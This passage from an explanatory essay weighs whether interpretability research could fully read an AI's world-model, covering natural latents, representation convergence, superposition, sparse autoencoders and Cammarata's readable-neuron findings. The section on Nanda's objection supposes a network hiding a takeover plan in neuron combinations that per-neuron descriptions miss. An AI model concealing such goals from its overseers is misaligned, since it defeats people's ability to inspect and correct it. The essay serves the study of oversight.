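Insufficient capability is harder to judge, since Ruthenis suggested that unity might become useful only at the level of artificial general intelligence. Researchers can still test whether more capable models pool more. In one test, researchers swapped the unstated step in a set of 50 questions. The answer changed accordingly in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three models from late 2025, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. In another test, they told the models to think about something, such as citrus fruit, while copying out an unrelated sentence, and the larger models tended to do this more reliably.

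That is weak support at best. The success rate rose once and then stopped rising, and it depends on both what each model does and how well the method works on it. The researchers don't know how the workspace changes with size. More importantly, the tests measure how well a model shares the information it is currently using, and this could improve greatly while the model's stored knowledge stayed just as scattered.

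There is reason to expect more pooling in future, however. Removing the shared patterns did much less harm when Claude wrote out the steps of a maths problem than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the written steps held some of the intermediate results that would otherwise have been in the pool. Nanda also points out in his commentary that larger and more capable models can do more in a single pass through the network. If models work through more steps without writing them down, they will need somewhere internal to keep the intermediate results, though these need not be in words.

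A lack of pressure seems to me to fit the evidence on storage best, though Ruthenis thought it the least likely explanation. Multi-step questions reward a network for combining facts, and networks have learned to do so, but very little rewards them for storing each fact only once. The Manhattan model trained on a city where no street ever closed, so a patchwork was good enough, and a network with trillions of parameters has room for many copies. The pressure might be greater for an AI that has to keep revising its knowledge for months, because each outdated copy could spoil a plan. Nobody has yet shown that such an AI would merge the copies instead of learning to check several of them.

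Scattered knowledge would not rule out a complete reading in principle, but it would remove much of the reason to think Ruthenis's version is feasible, since he expected researchers to work out one format and then read everything written in it. If only the pool has a common format, researchers could read it to see what an AI is considering at a given moment, which would be valuable. They would still have to work through the stores behind it one at a time, including those that only a single habit uses.

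## Whether its concepts would be ones people can understand

Even if researchers found every place where a network stores its knowledge, they might find concepts there that no person has. The delivery robot's ten-centimetre squares are easy to understand, because people can see how they add up to a corridor. But an AI that knew far more chemistry than people do might divide up the subject in ways no chemist has thought of.

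The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that an AI will rarely have concepts people can't understand. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates the reason with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs moves, because noise soon swamps the hairs' effects. Anything else fleeing the cat would need the same information.

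### The gas in the box

Wentworth's standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is a gas in a closed box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities. If it makes the error ten times larger, someone who knew the velocities to 30 decimal places would know nothing useful about them after about 30 collisions. A superintelligence that knew them to 60 decimal places would lose that knowledge only about 30 collisions later, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second.

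Collisions between gas molecules in a box don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, these three numbers summarise everything that could help anyone predict the gas. This is true for a person, an alien or an AI, because it depends on how the gas behaves and not on how the observer thinks. Under Wentworth's more general Telephone Theorem, information that travels far or lasts long must be approximately conserved.

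Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, disputes the example, arguing that physics alone doesn't fix the large-scale description of a gas. To calculate entropy, for instance, physicists usually count the arrangements of molecules that look the same from outside. They must first choose how finely to divide up positions and velocities, and different choices give different answers. She also points out that a gas of photons has a temperature although it contains no molecules, so temperature doesn't correspond to a single microscopic property.

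Neither point seems to weaken Wentworth's example much. Energy, particle number and volume don't depend on how finely anyone divides up the box, and Wentworth only needs temperature to summarise the gas in the example. Stakenborg's doubt about whether the example generalises is more serious. A gas that has settled down in a sealed box is an unusually simple system, whereas an office building never settles down and nobody has a list of its conserved quantities.

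### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made the idea precise enough to prove something about it. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as one day's records for two side doors of the robot's building. A natural latent for them is a variable with two properties:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable, which means it accounts for everything they have in common.
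- X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

Whether the day is a public holiday has both properties. At noon each door is open on an ordinary day and locked on a holiday, so either record is enough to tell which kind of day it was. Once someone knows that, one door's record doesn't help predict the other's, because people prop the doors open on different nights for unrelated reasons. Similarly, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two distant regions of a gas.

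Suppose that B is a concept anyone could recover from either part, and that A is whatever another mind uses to account for what the parts have in common. The theorem is that A determines B, so the other mind has all the information it needs to work out B, even if it has never thought of B.

In the proof, H(B | A) is the average number of bits that someone who knows A still needs to specify B, and I(X₁; X₂ | A) is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once A is known.

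1. Split what is unknown about B into the part that X₁ would reveal and the part that it wouldn't: H(B | A) = I(B; X₁ | A) + H(B | A, X₁). Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so H(B | A, X₁) ≤ H(B | X₁).
2. X₁ can't reveal more about B than it reveals about B and X₂ together: I(B; X₁ | A) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | A) + I(B; X₁ | A, X₂).
3. X₁ also can't reveal more about B than is still unknown once someone has A and X₂: I(B; X₁ | A, X₂) ≤ H(B | A, X₂) ≤ H(B | X₂).

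Putting these together gives

H(B | A) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | A) + H(B | X₁) + H(B | X₂).

If the parts are exactly independent given A, and each part exactly determines B, then all three terms on the right are zero, so A determines B. If these conditions hold only approximately, the formula limits how much uncertainty about B can remain once A is known.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the two are equally likely beforehand, so specifying which kind of coin it is takes one bit. B is the kind of coin, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of flips. Another mind might think about the machine that made the coin, or might memorise the first batch. Given either one, the batches are independent, so the first term is zero.

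| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after one batch | Limit on H(B \| A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 10 | 0.065 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 100 | 0.00000000005 bits | 0.0000000001 bits |

With one flip per batch, the limit is greater than the one bit there was to know, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 flips per batch, the other mind's concept determines the kind of coin almost perfectly, whatever that concept is.

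Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 and the question is whether most flips in a batch of 1,000 are heads. The limit is about 0.12 bits, and nearly all of this comes from coins that are close to fair, because two batches of flips from such a coin can easily have different majorities.

They also prove that natural latents are the only concepts with this guarantee. The other mind could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its concept, so B must be recoverable from each.

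### What the theorem leaves open

If "tree" is a natural latent, any AI that accounts for what the parts of a forest have in common has enough information to recover "tree". Ruthenis needs this to point an AI at the things people care about, but a complete reading also requires people to understand the AI's concepts. The theorem guarantees that people's concepts determine an AI's concept only if the AI's concept is itself a natural latent. For example, an AI that had memorised the first 100 flips could work out the kind of coin, but a person who knew only the kind of coin could not work out the flips.

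Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect AIs to use natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the parts share, so a system with limited room for passing information around will tend to drop everything else. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

The theorem also assumes that both minds make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and agree on what the two parts are. The choice of parts can change which latents are natural. A single picture from the loading bay camera can't show that the camera is frozen, so "frozen" is not a natural latent for two single pictures. If the pictures normally flicker a little, two five-minute stretches of them would each show it.

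*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* points out that "dog" is not a natural latent for a dog's atoms, since you can't tell from a single atom what animal it belongs to. It would work better for the dog's cells, because almost every cell contains the dog's DNA.

Some sets of parts have no natural latent. Two parts, X₁ and X₂, have an exact natural latent only if something computed from X₁ always equals something computed from X₂, and the parts are independent once that value is known. Most interesting cases are approximate. The errors grow with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500 rolls each.

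Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only what information a mind has, not how the mind encodes it or how hard it would be to extract.

In his update at the end of 2025, Wentworth admitted several other gaps. His theory may identify which variables belong in a law, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but not how they are related. It doesn't explain why technical descriptions so often take the form of diagrams with boxes and lines, or whether everything can be described that way. It also gives no efficient way to get from a summary back to realistic detail. Someone who knows the temperature can't easily generate a plausible arrangement of molecules for one small region, because they would first need a plausible arrangement around its edges. Anyone reading a world-model would want its laws and details as well as a list of the things in it. Wentworth and Lorell have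 moved their main effort from natural latents to finding the next idea, and they don't yet know what it will look like.

Some commenters on the update thought the approach was too simple. One complained that it treats particular objects, such as one tree, the same way as categories, such as trees in general. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. The theorem is still correct, but it covers only a small part of what it takes to have a concept.

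### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, AI models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and better, even if one learned from pictures and another from text, because they are all approaching the true statistical structure of the world. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge. They also mention that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies already have most of the concepts and only need the labels.

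Researchers can measure how similar two models are without decoding either of them. For example, they might give 1,000 photographs to one model and the photographs' captions to another. For each photograph and its caption, they list the ten other pairs with the most similar activations in each model, then count how many pairs appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 pairs on average, so an average overlap of two pairs would be 20 times the chance level.

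Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity between networks tend to rise with network size, even when the networks have not become more alike. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores the same networks get when the items are randomly mismatched. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared. Picture and text models still had similar sets of near neighbours for each item, but the distances between neighbours did not match.

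*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* (2026) argues that comparing local measures with overall ones changes both the scale and the kind of thing measured. The local measures capture which items are related, while the overall measures capture exact positions, so a difference between their results could come from either change.

Shared neighbours are decent evidence that networks group things in similar ways, but weak evidence that they share concepts. Two models can put spaniels next to terriers for different reasons. A model trained on photographs might do it because the dogs look alike, and a model trained on text because people write about them in similar contexts.

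Stakenborg accepts that models are converging but attributes this to their training data. People took the photographs and wrote the text, choosing subjects that interest people. Models trained on this material could share concepts with each other and with us even if the world favoured no particular concepts. She suspects that a model trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics, or on the motions of galaxies, would settle on different concepts. Pooling all the data might not help, she argues, because physicists use different theories at different scales, and these don't always fit together neatly.

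A commenter on her post had done experiments that support part of this and count against another part. A network that could memorise its training text learned nothing that transferred to new text, while the same kind of network formed concepts that did transfer when the text was too long to memorise, so convergence isn't automatic. The method, which learns from which things occur close together, also worked on data about gene activity, where shared human writing can't easily explain its success. On one test there, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 and a standard comparison scored 0.53.

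The disagreement matters less for today's language models than for later ones. If models share our concepts because they learned from our writing, researchers can still use those shared concepts to interpret them. But this advantage could fade as AIs learn more from their own experiments or simulations, and people would most need help with the subjects AIs learned that way.

There is also a selection effect because, as Stakenborg notes, researchers tend to report the features they recognise. Anthropic's method for Claude starts from a list of words, so it could not have found a concept that no language has a word for.

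*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions the idea that there is one best way to represent the world, which would make any difference between two good models noise. Some systems may share representations that others lack. The robot's squares and the manager's rooms are both good ways to represent the same building, and neither is a faulty version of the other.

### Many ways to group the same people

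In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis raised a version of this problem himself. An AI that learned about people one country at a time would form concepts of ethnic groups, which mostly constrain appearance. Learning by industry would instead produce concepts like "mathematician" and "artist", which constrain interests and abilities, and learning by political movement would produce concepts that constrain beliefs. Nobody could recover "mathematician" from concepts of ethnic groups.

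Ruthenis didn't think this was exactly a problem, because each grouping reflects a real regularity, though he admitted that focusing on one regularity excludes others. This is consistent with the theorem, under which two natural latents are equivalent only when they belong to the same parts. For example, what two mathematicians have in common differs from what two Norwegians have in common.

A single world-model can also hold several groupings. In one of Ruthenis's later examples, three of a city's six people work for a company, three belong to a political movement, and one person does both. That person's entry connects to both the company and the movement.

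The number of possible groupings is a bigger difficulty. Even six people can form 57 different groups of two or more. Some groupings fit the world better than others, but those that fit well probably still far outnumber the ones people have names for. The robot might have a concept of "people who come back from lunch by the east lift", because they block its route at ten past one. Nobody else has needed this concept, but anyone can understand it in a few seconds.

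Ruthenis agreed with a commenter that an AI would learn only the concepts it had a use for. Someone interpreting its world-model therefore can't just work through a list of human concepts, because the AI will lack some of them and have many others that aren't on the list. This makes interpretation take longer, but not impossible.

### Humour, love and trees

A commenter on Wentworth's update proposed an exception to the natural abstraction hypothesis for concepts that depend on having a particular kind of mind. "Love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" may be natural for people but not for AIs.

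The obvious reply is that an AI that has to predict people needs to know what they find funny. Ruthenis argued more generally that an AI will learn complicated human concepts if getting a detail wrong would spoil its predictions. Another commenter on his post pointed out that even tiny language networks contain a clear signal for whether a text is happy or sad.

However, an AI that predicts people may learn only how people judge things. According to *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, training on internet text rewards a language model for learning the procedure people use to decide whether something is a tree, but not for learning what is actually a tree. People using that procedure would mistake a very good plastic tree for a real one. As in the diamond puzzle, an AI that pursued "what people would call a tree" would accept the plastic one as readily as a real one.

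For humour the gap is much smaller, because being funny is mostly a matter of people finding something funny. So the concepts that seem most tied to human minds may be among the easier ones to find in a model trained on human writing. Love is harder, because people can be wrong about whether they are in love.

A complete reading may also have to include concepts that are natural only for an AI, just as some may be natural only for human minds. The robot might have a concept for a certain kind of mismatch between its wheel sensors and its camera, which usually means the floor is wet. People don't have wheel sensors, but they could follow an explanation. An AI that had compared millions of documents might have concepts that take far longer to explain.

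### Learned properly and within reach

A natural concept helps a reader only if the network has learned it properly. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* warned that this depends on training, in which each small step has to improve the network's predictions a little. If a concept is useless until 1,000 pieces are in place, the time to find it grows exponentially with the number of pieces, so in practice training never will. If the pieces become useful in groups of 50, the time depends mainly on the size of one group. The commenter hadn't worked out the mathematics properly, but there is a known example. Suppose a light is on exactly when an odd number of switches in a hidden set of 20 are up. Someone who has identified 19 of the 20 still can't predict the light better than by guessing.

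A network might therefore learn a rough substitute that is easier to reach. If its concept of a tree is "something green on top of something brown", a researcher who labels it "tree" will misdescribe what the network computes, even though the label fits nearly every photograph. This mistake is easier to make when the concept looks familiar.

The last requirement is that people can grasp the concept. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim gives the example of the Korean word "jeong", which she could explain only by first explaining a lot about Korean culture. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, since they don't even share basics like having families and wanting to survive. Her example of something only a machine knew is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match, astonishing expert players. She concludes that people would have to expand what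 they know. Ruthenis is more hopeful, and predicts from the compression argument that even alien concepts will have definitions people can follow in short steps.

Some facts may have no short explanation. Methanol freezes at about −98°C, and a commenter on Wentworth's update thought nobody could explain intuitively why it isn't −96°C, because too many influences interact. People can understand the program that calculates the number by simulating the molecules, but not why the number comes out as it does. Another commenter thought a textbook could give a rougher explanation, perhaps of why it isn't −108°C. A network that had memorised the number would be easy to interpret, but one that had learned its own shortcuts for predicting freezing points might contain hundreds of intermediate quantities that make sense only together.

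Suppose an AI has 1,000 concepts, and each has a 98% chance of being natural, a 98% chance of being properly learned and a 98% chance of being within human grasp. If these chances are independent, about 59 of the concepts would fail at least one condition. People might be able to work out some of these one at a time. But the failures probably wouldn't be random, because they are most likely in subjects where the AI knows much more than people do, which is also where people would most want to understand it.

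## Whether the contents are stored in a form that can be decoded

Researchers have to find an AI's concepts among the network's numbers before they can try to understand them. In the early 2020s, most researchers gave up on reading single neurons and turned to features, because many neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are readable after all. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped make the original case against reading single neurons.

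### Three features in two numbers

The main explanation for the jumble was superposition. A small case has three features and only two numbers to store them in. Suppose the robot has to record whether the floor is wet, whether the lift is broken and whether a camera is frozen, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It could give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- wet floor: (1, 0)
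- broken lift: (−0.5, 0.87)
- frozen camera: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a situation by adding up the directions of the features that are true of it. To read one feature back, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

If the floor is wet and the other two statements are false, the stored numbers are (1, 0). The readout for the floor is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero, so no information is lost. If the floor is wet and the lift is broken, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts for both are 0.5, half the correct value. If all three statements are true, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the network loses the information about all three.

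This only helps if the features rarely occur together. The alternative is to use the two numbers for two of the features and always guess the average for the third. The table gives the average squared error of both methods.

| Chance that each feature is active | Chance that two or more are active at once | Error with all three stored | Error with the third guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.004 | 0.048 |
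| 20% | 10% | 0.072 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they really do store features this way. When features were common, a network kept the most important ones, one for each number it had, and ignored the rest. When features were rare, it packed in more by arranging them in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The researchers measured how much room each feature gets with

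Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the features, including the feature itself. For the robot's triangle this is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), so each feature gets two-thirds of a dimension.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that a small network could do simple calculations on features stored this way. They suggested that a real network might behave like a noisy copy of a much larger one with a neuron for every feature, but said it was very unclear how much of their work would apply to real networks.

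The robot stores a wet floor, a broken lift and a frozen camera along three tidy directions, but a reader has to know what those directions are. The first stored number changes in all three cases, so anyone who looked only at that number might conclude that it was a jumble.

### Looking for the directions

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find such directions. The autoencoder sees many examples of a network's activations, h, and learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on. It describes each example as a sum of these directions with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, which can't be negative. Training makes this total as small as possible:

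|h − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the description. The second adds a penalty for every direction used, so training favors descriptions that use only a few, and the researcher chooses λ to set how strongly. Given enough of the robot's activations, an autoencoder with room for three directions should learn three that are close to the right ones.

If the autoencoder has room for a fourth entry, it may use it. When the floor is wet and the lift is broken, it can describe the stored numbers, (0.5, 0.87), as "wet floor" plus "broken lift", each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But (0.5, 0.87) has length 1, so a separate entry pointing in that direction would describe the same situation for a penalty of λ. The autoencoder would then list "wet floor while the lift is broken" as a feature, although the network stores only three. The list therefore depends partly on how many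 entries the researcher allowed.

Hopes for sparse autoencoders were high in 2023, when researchers used them to find features such as one for "God" in a language model with only 512 neurons. Those hopes had fallen far by 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same AI got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text or on text with no apparent connection. Even two autoencoders trained on the same activations find partly different features if they start from different random values.

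The reconstructions also lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders into a single layer of a language model usually made the model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying a circuit means doing this in several layers at once. Bushnaq thought few people outside the field realised this, partly because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao largely agreed, and Nanda thought the claim seemed true but that the damage was hard to convert into compute.

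Researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They still got features that looked interpretable, and the usual overall scores often couldn't distinguish these from the features of trained networks. One possible reason is that text already has this kind of structure and a random calculation mostly preserves it. Some features of trained networks clearly do come from learning. But a list of readable features might describe the input text better than what the network does with it, and such a list would not be faithful to the network.

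Together with the disappointing results at Google DeepMind, this ended most hopes of finding one true dictionary that would list everything a network represents.

### The cat, the car and the letter V

Cammarata thinks the field went wrong before it built the dictionaries. Its most famous example of a jumbled neuron was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google released in 2014. The neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated things. When he looked at the same pictures again and spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common, he saw a V shape.

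The new description makes predictions that "cats and cars" doesn't. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times, it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

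The same 2020 paper described a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread across neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for a later layer to use. This was the original example of superposition in a real network. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so nothing is stored there. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

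His alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that during training a neuron learns one pattern, then others related to it, then others related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the phrase and the letters were unrelated. In another model, a neuron responded to "pr", to some scrambled-looking web addresses and to Bengali text. Once decoded, the addresses also contained "pr" words.

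Superposition and recursive generalization both predict neurons that respond to more than one thing. Under superposition, a network assigns unrelated things to the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one of them gives a reader almost no clue to the others. Under recursive generalization, the things are related, so knowing one does help a reader guess the rest.

Cammarata's best evidence for the second explanation comes from varying the size of the network. If superposition were the cause, shrinking a network should make its neurons mix more unrelated features. But when he trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small ones had coarser neurons. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds.

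The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames the model's design. When he added later improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. These results all come from image models, and Cammarata himself judged which neurons counted as readable.

He has also changed his mind about neurons, which he used to think of as nouns, such as a car or a curve. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he now compares them to "control flow", the part of a program that decides which instructions run next. On this view it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out than what it stands for. That is harder to apply to a world-model, because a network of gates may have no entry that a reader can look up for a fact such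 as "the lift takes 40 seconds". The network may hold that fact only in the way many gates act when a question about the lift arrives.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI used AI to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small model. By its most generous measure, it could interpret 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, or roughly 5,200. In 2026, Cammarata found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

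For Qwen3-32B, a newer language model from Alibaba, the estimates are higher still. Researchers counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately, because a neuron can do different things when its activation is high and when it is strongly negative. Roughly 90% of these ends had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

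The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they do not show a rise over three years. They come from different models, and one counts whole neurons while the other counts their ends. More importantly, the standard changed. The 2023 project had an AI write an explanation of each neuron, then tested how well another AI could predict the neuron's activations from it. A neuron with a sensible function would fail if the explanation was clumsy. The new figures rest on a judgement about whether the things that activate a neuron belong together.

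The 70% and 1.7% figures come from the same model, and random variation in which 500 neurons were chosen could move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. The jump is therefore real in the sense that somebody now sees one meaning in many neurons where the old method found none. We can't tell from the percentages how much of it comes from better tools and how much from a more forgiving standard.

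Cammarata says the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on where one sets the threshold, and largely on whether weak activations count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he counts only strong activations and looks more closely at small samples, he puts the share nearer 97%. He warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

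Researchers also risk seeing patterns that aren't there. Hyperdimensional illustrates the new approach with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things. These seem unrelated until one notices that Italy produces them all. But a determined person can find something in common between almost any five things, and plenty of countries make insulin. The explanation is only credible if it correctly predicts what else the neuron will respond to, such as Parmesan.

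### Testing the descriptions

In November, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues (2026) published such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They first measured how much of the neurons' activity matters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations each time the model ran raised its prediction error by 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning about scales applies here too, since a small rise in error can correspond to a fair amount of training.

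They then traced which parts of the network drive each neuron and which parts use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than any other. Some were "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they had several separate roles. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second role for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

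- **Detection.** Using only the description, an AI judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a given passage, compared with random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that an AI had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
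- **Writing.** An AI used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy because a passage about a sinking liner looks nothing like random text. The simulation test is much closer to what a complete reading needs, and it leaves 27% unrepaired even among strong activations. Still, the tests reduce the worst of the worry about cleverness, because an invented connection wouldn't let an AI write text that activates the neuron.

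### Where overlap may remain

Even if neurons are mostly readable, the network may store concepts in superposition elsewhere. For each word, a language model carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Neurons read from this list and add to it, and attention heads copy information between the lists for different words. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would create too much noise.

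Both sides would then be partly right. The two numbers in the toy model behave like the stream, because the network doesn't replace their negative values with zero until it reads them back. Somebody reading a world-model wants both the neurons, which would show how the robot works out that a camera is frozen, and the stream, which would hold the conclusion that the camera is frozen now.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, study what each neuron adds to the model's residual stream instead of what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description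 of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John".

They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is the strongest support for a shared format in recent work on neurons, because a reader who learned what an addition means in one layer could recognise it in others. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally stood for something related to the fact. To find where a model stores the Gospel's authorship, someone would have to identify many neurons, including the "John" neuron.

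Some concepts may not fit in a single direction. In vision models, Goodfire has found a rabbit feature that takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. When a wolf walks across a video, the numbers that represent it change as it moves. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to use one method for the residual stream, another for attention, and fairly direct reading for the neurons. If he is right, they will have to work out at least three formats.

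### Nanda's socks

Reactions to the essay divided largely by profession. One OpenAI employee thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while many interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was good work but not much more. Nanda had a similar view but was slightly more critical. IBTimes UK reports that he called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of Cammarata's examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied with a parable and didn't accept the essay's conclusions. He seems to have become at most slightly less pessimistic.

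Nanda's most important objection would apply even if every neuron had only one meaning. According to Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects and one that recognises socks could be part of a plan to take over the world when they activate together. Nobody would notice this from reading the descriptions of the two neurons, and GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs to check.

Cammarata's treatment of the car circuit suggests a partial answer. If a combination of neurons matters, some later part of the network has to respond to it, and researchers can look for that part, as he did when he found none that responded to the car. A neuron that activates only for pointed objects and socks together would have its own description, though a very strange one. Looking for such a response works less well if it is spread thinly over thousands of neurons or lies in the weak activations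 that the tests left out. Whether anyone could rule out these possibilities is a harder question than whether neurons are readable.

It is also unclear whether any of this applies to the strongest models. Cammarata reports similar results in Kimi K3, a model with trillions of parameters, but the detailed tests are on a much smaller one. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods would work on their unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the methods to transfer.

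### Piece by piece, only faster

Ruthenis hoped to work out one format and then read everything in it. Even if Cammarata is right about everything, Goodfire's agents wouldn't achieve that, because they study one neuron at a time and base each description on its own experiments. But using agents makes it more practical to study neurons individually. If an agent needs ten minutes for each neuron and a network has ten million of them, the job takes about 1.7 million hours, which 10,000 agents working at once would finish in a week.

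That removes the main reason for wanting a shared format, which was that reading a world-model one feature at a time would take too long. An agent that studies every neuron could also find facts that the network stores in other formats, such as the one about the frozen loading bay camera.

Reading all ten million descriptions at ten seconds each would take one person about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work, so people would have to rely on other AIs to search and summarise them. Somebody would also have to check the neuron-by-neuron descriptions again after every round of training, in case a neuron had started responding to something new, whereas a person who knew the storage format could read new entries as they were added.

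### The whole network or only the world-model

Ruthenis singled out the world-model because he expected it to be regular, while researchers would have to work out goals and habits one by one. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks that reading a whole network may be easier than reading only the parts people care about most. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer supplies letters for the ones that cross it. If researchers know what feeds into a neuron and what uses its output, few descriptions of that neuron will fit. Larger models also help, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise.

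He gives the example that someone who searches a network only for "deception" will probably find something vague, because the behaviour is likely to come from many smaller mechanisms that nobody would have thought to name. The neurons he has found support this. One of the most common types responds to a feeling or a social cue, such as the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative.

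If he is right, reading only the world-model saves little work. Neurons aren't labeled as part of the robot's map or part of its habit of slowing down at corners, so a researcher would have to work out what each one does before knowing whether to skip it. Even if half of them turned out to belong to habits and goals, the researcher would already have done most of the work on them, and ignoring them would mean losing half the clues for interpreting the rest. Reading everything would also reveal the goals and plans that Ruthenis was prepared to leave unread.

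The crossword comparison also shows a risk, since a wrong answer supplies wrong letters to the answers that cross it. For years, anyone who took the V-shape neuron for a mixture of cats and cars would have misread every later neuron that used it to recognise a pointed shape. If agents describe millions of neurons and base each description on those of neighbouring neurons, they could produce descriptions that agree with each other but share the same errors. Cammarata calls it "highly speculative" that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, and so far he has mostly understood one image model.

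## Whether anyone could know that nothing was missed

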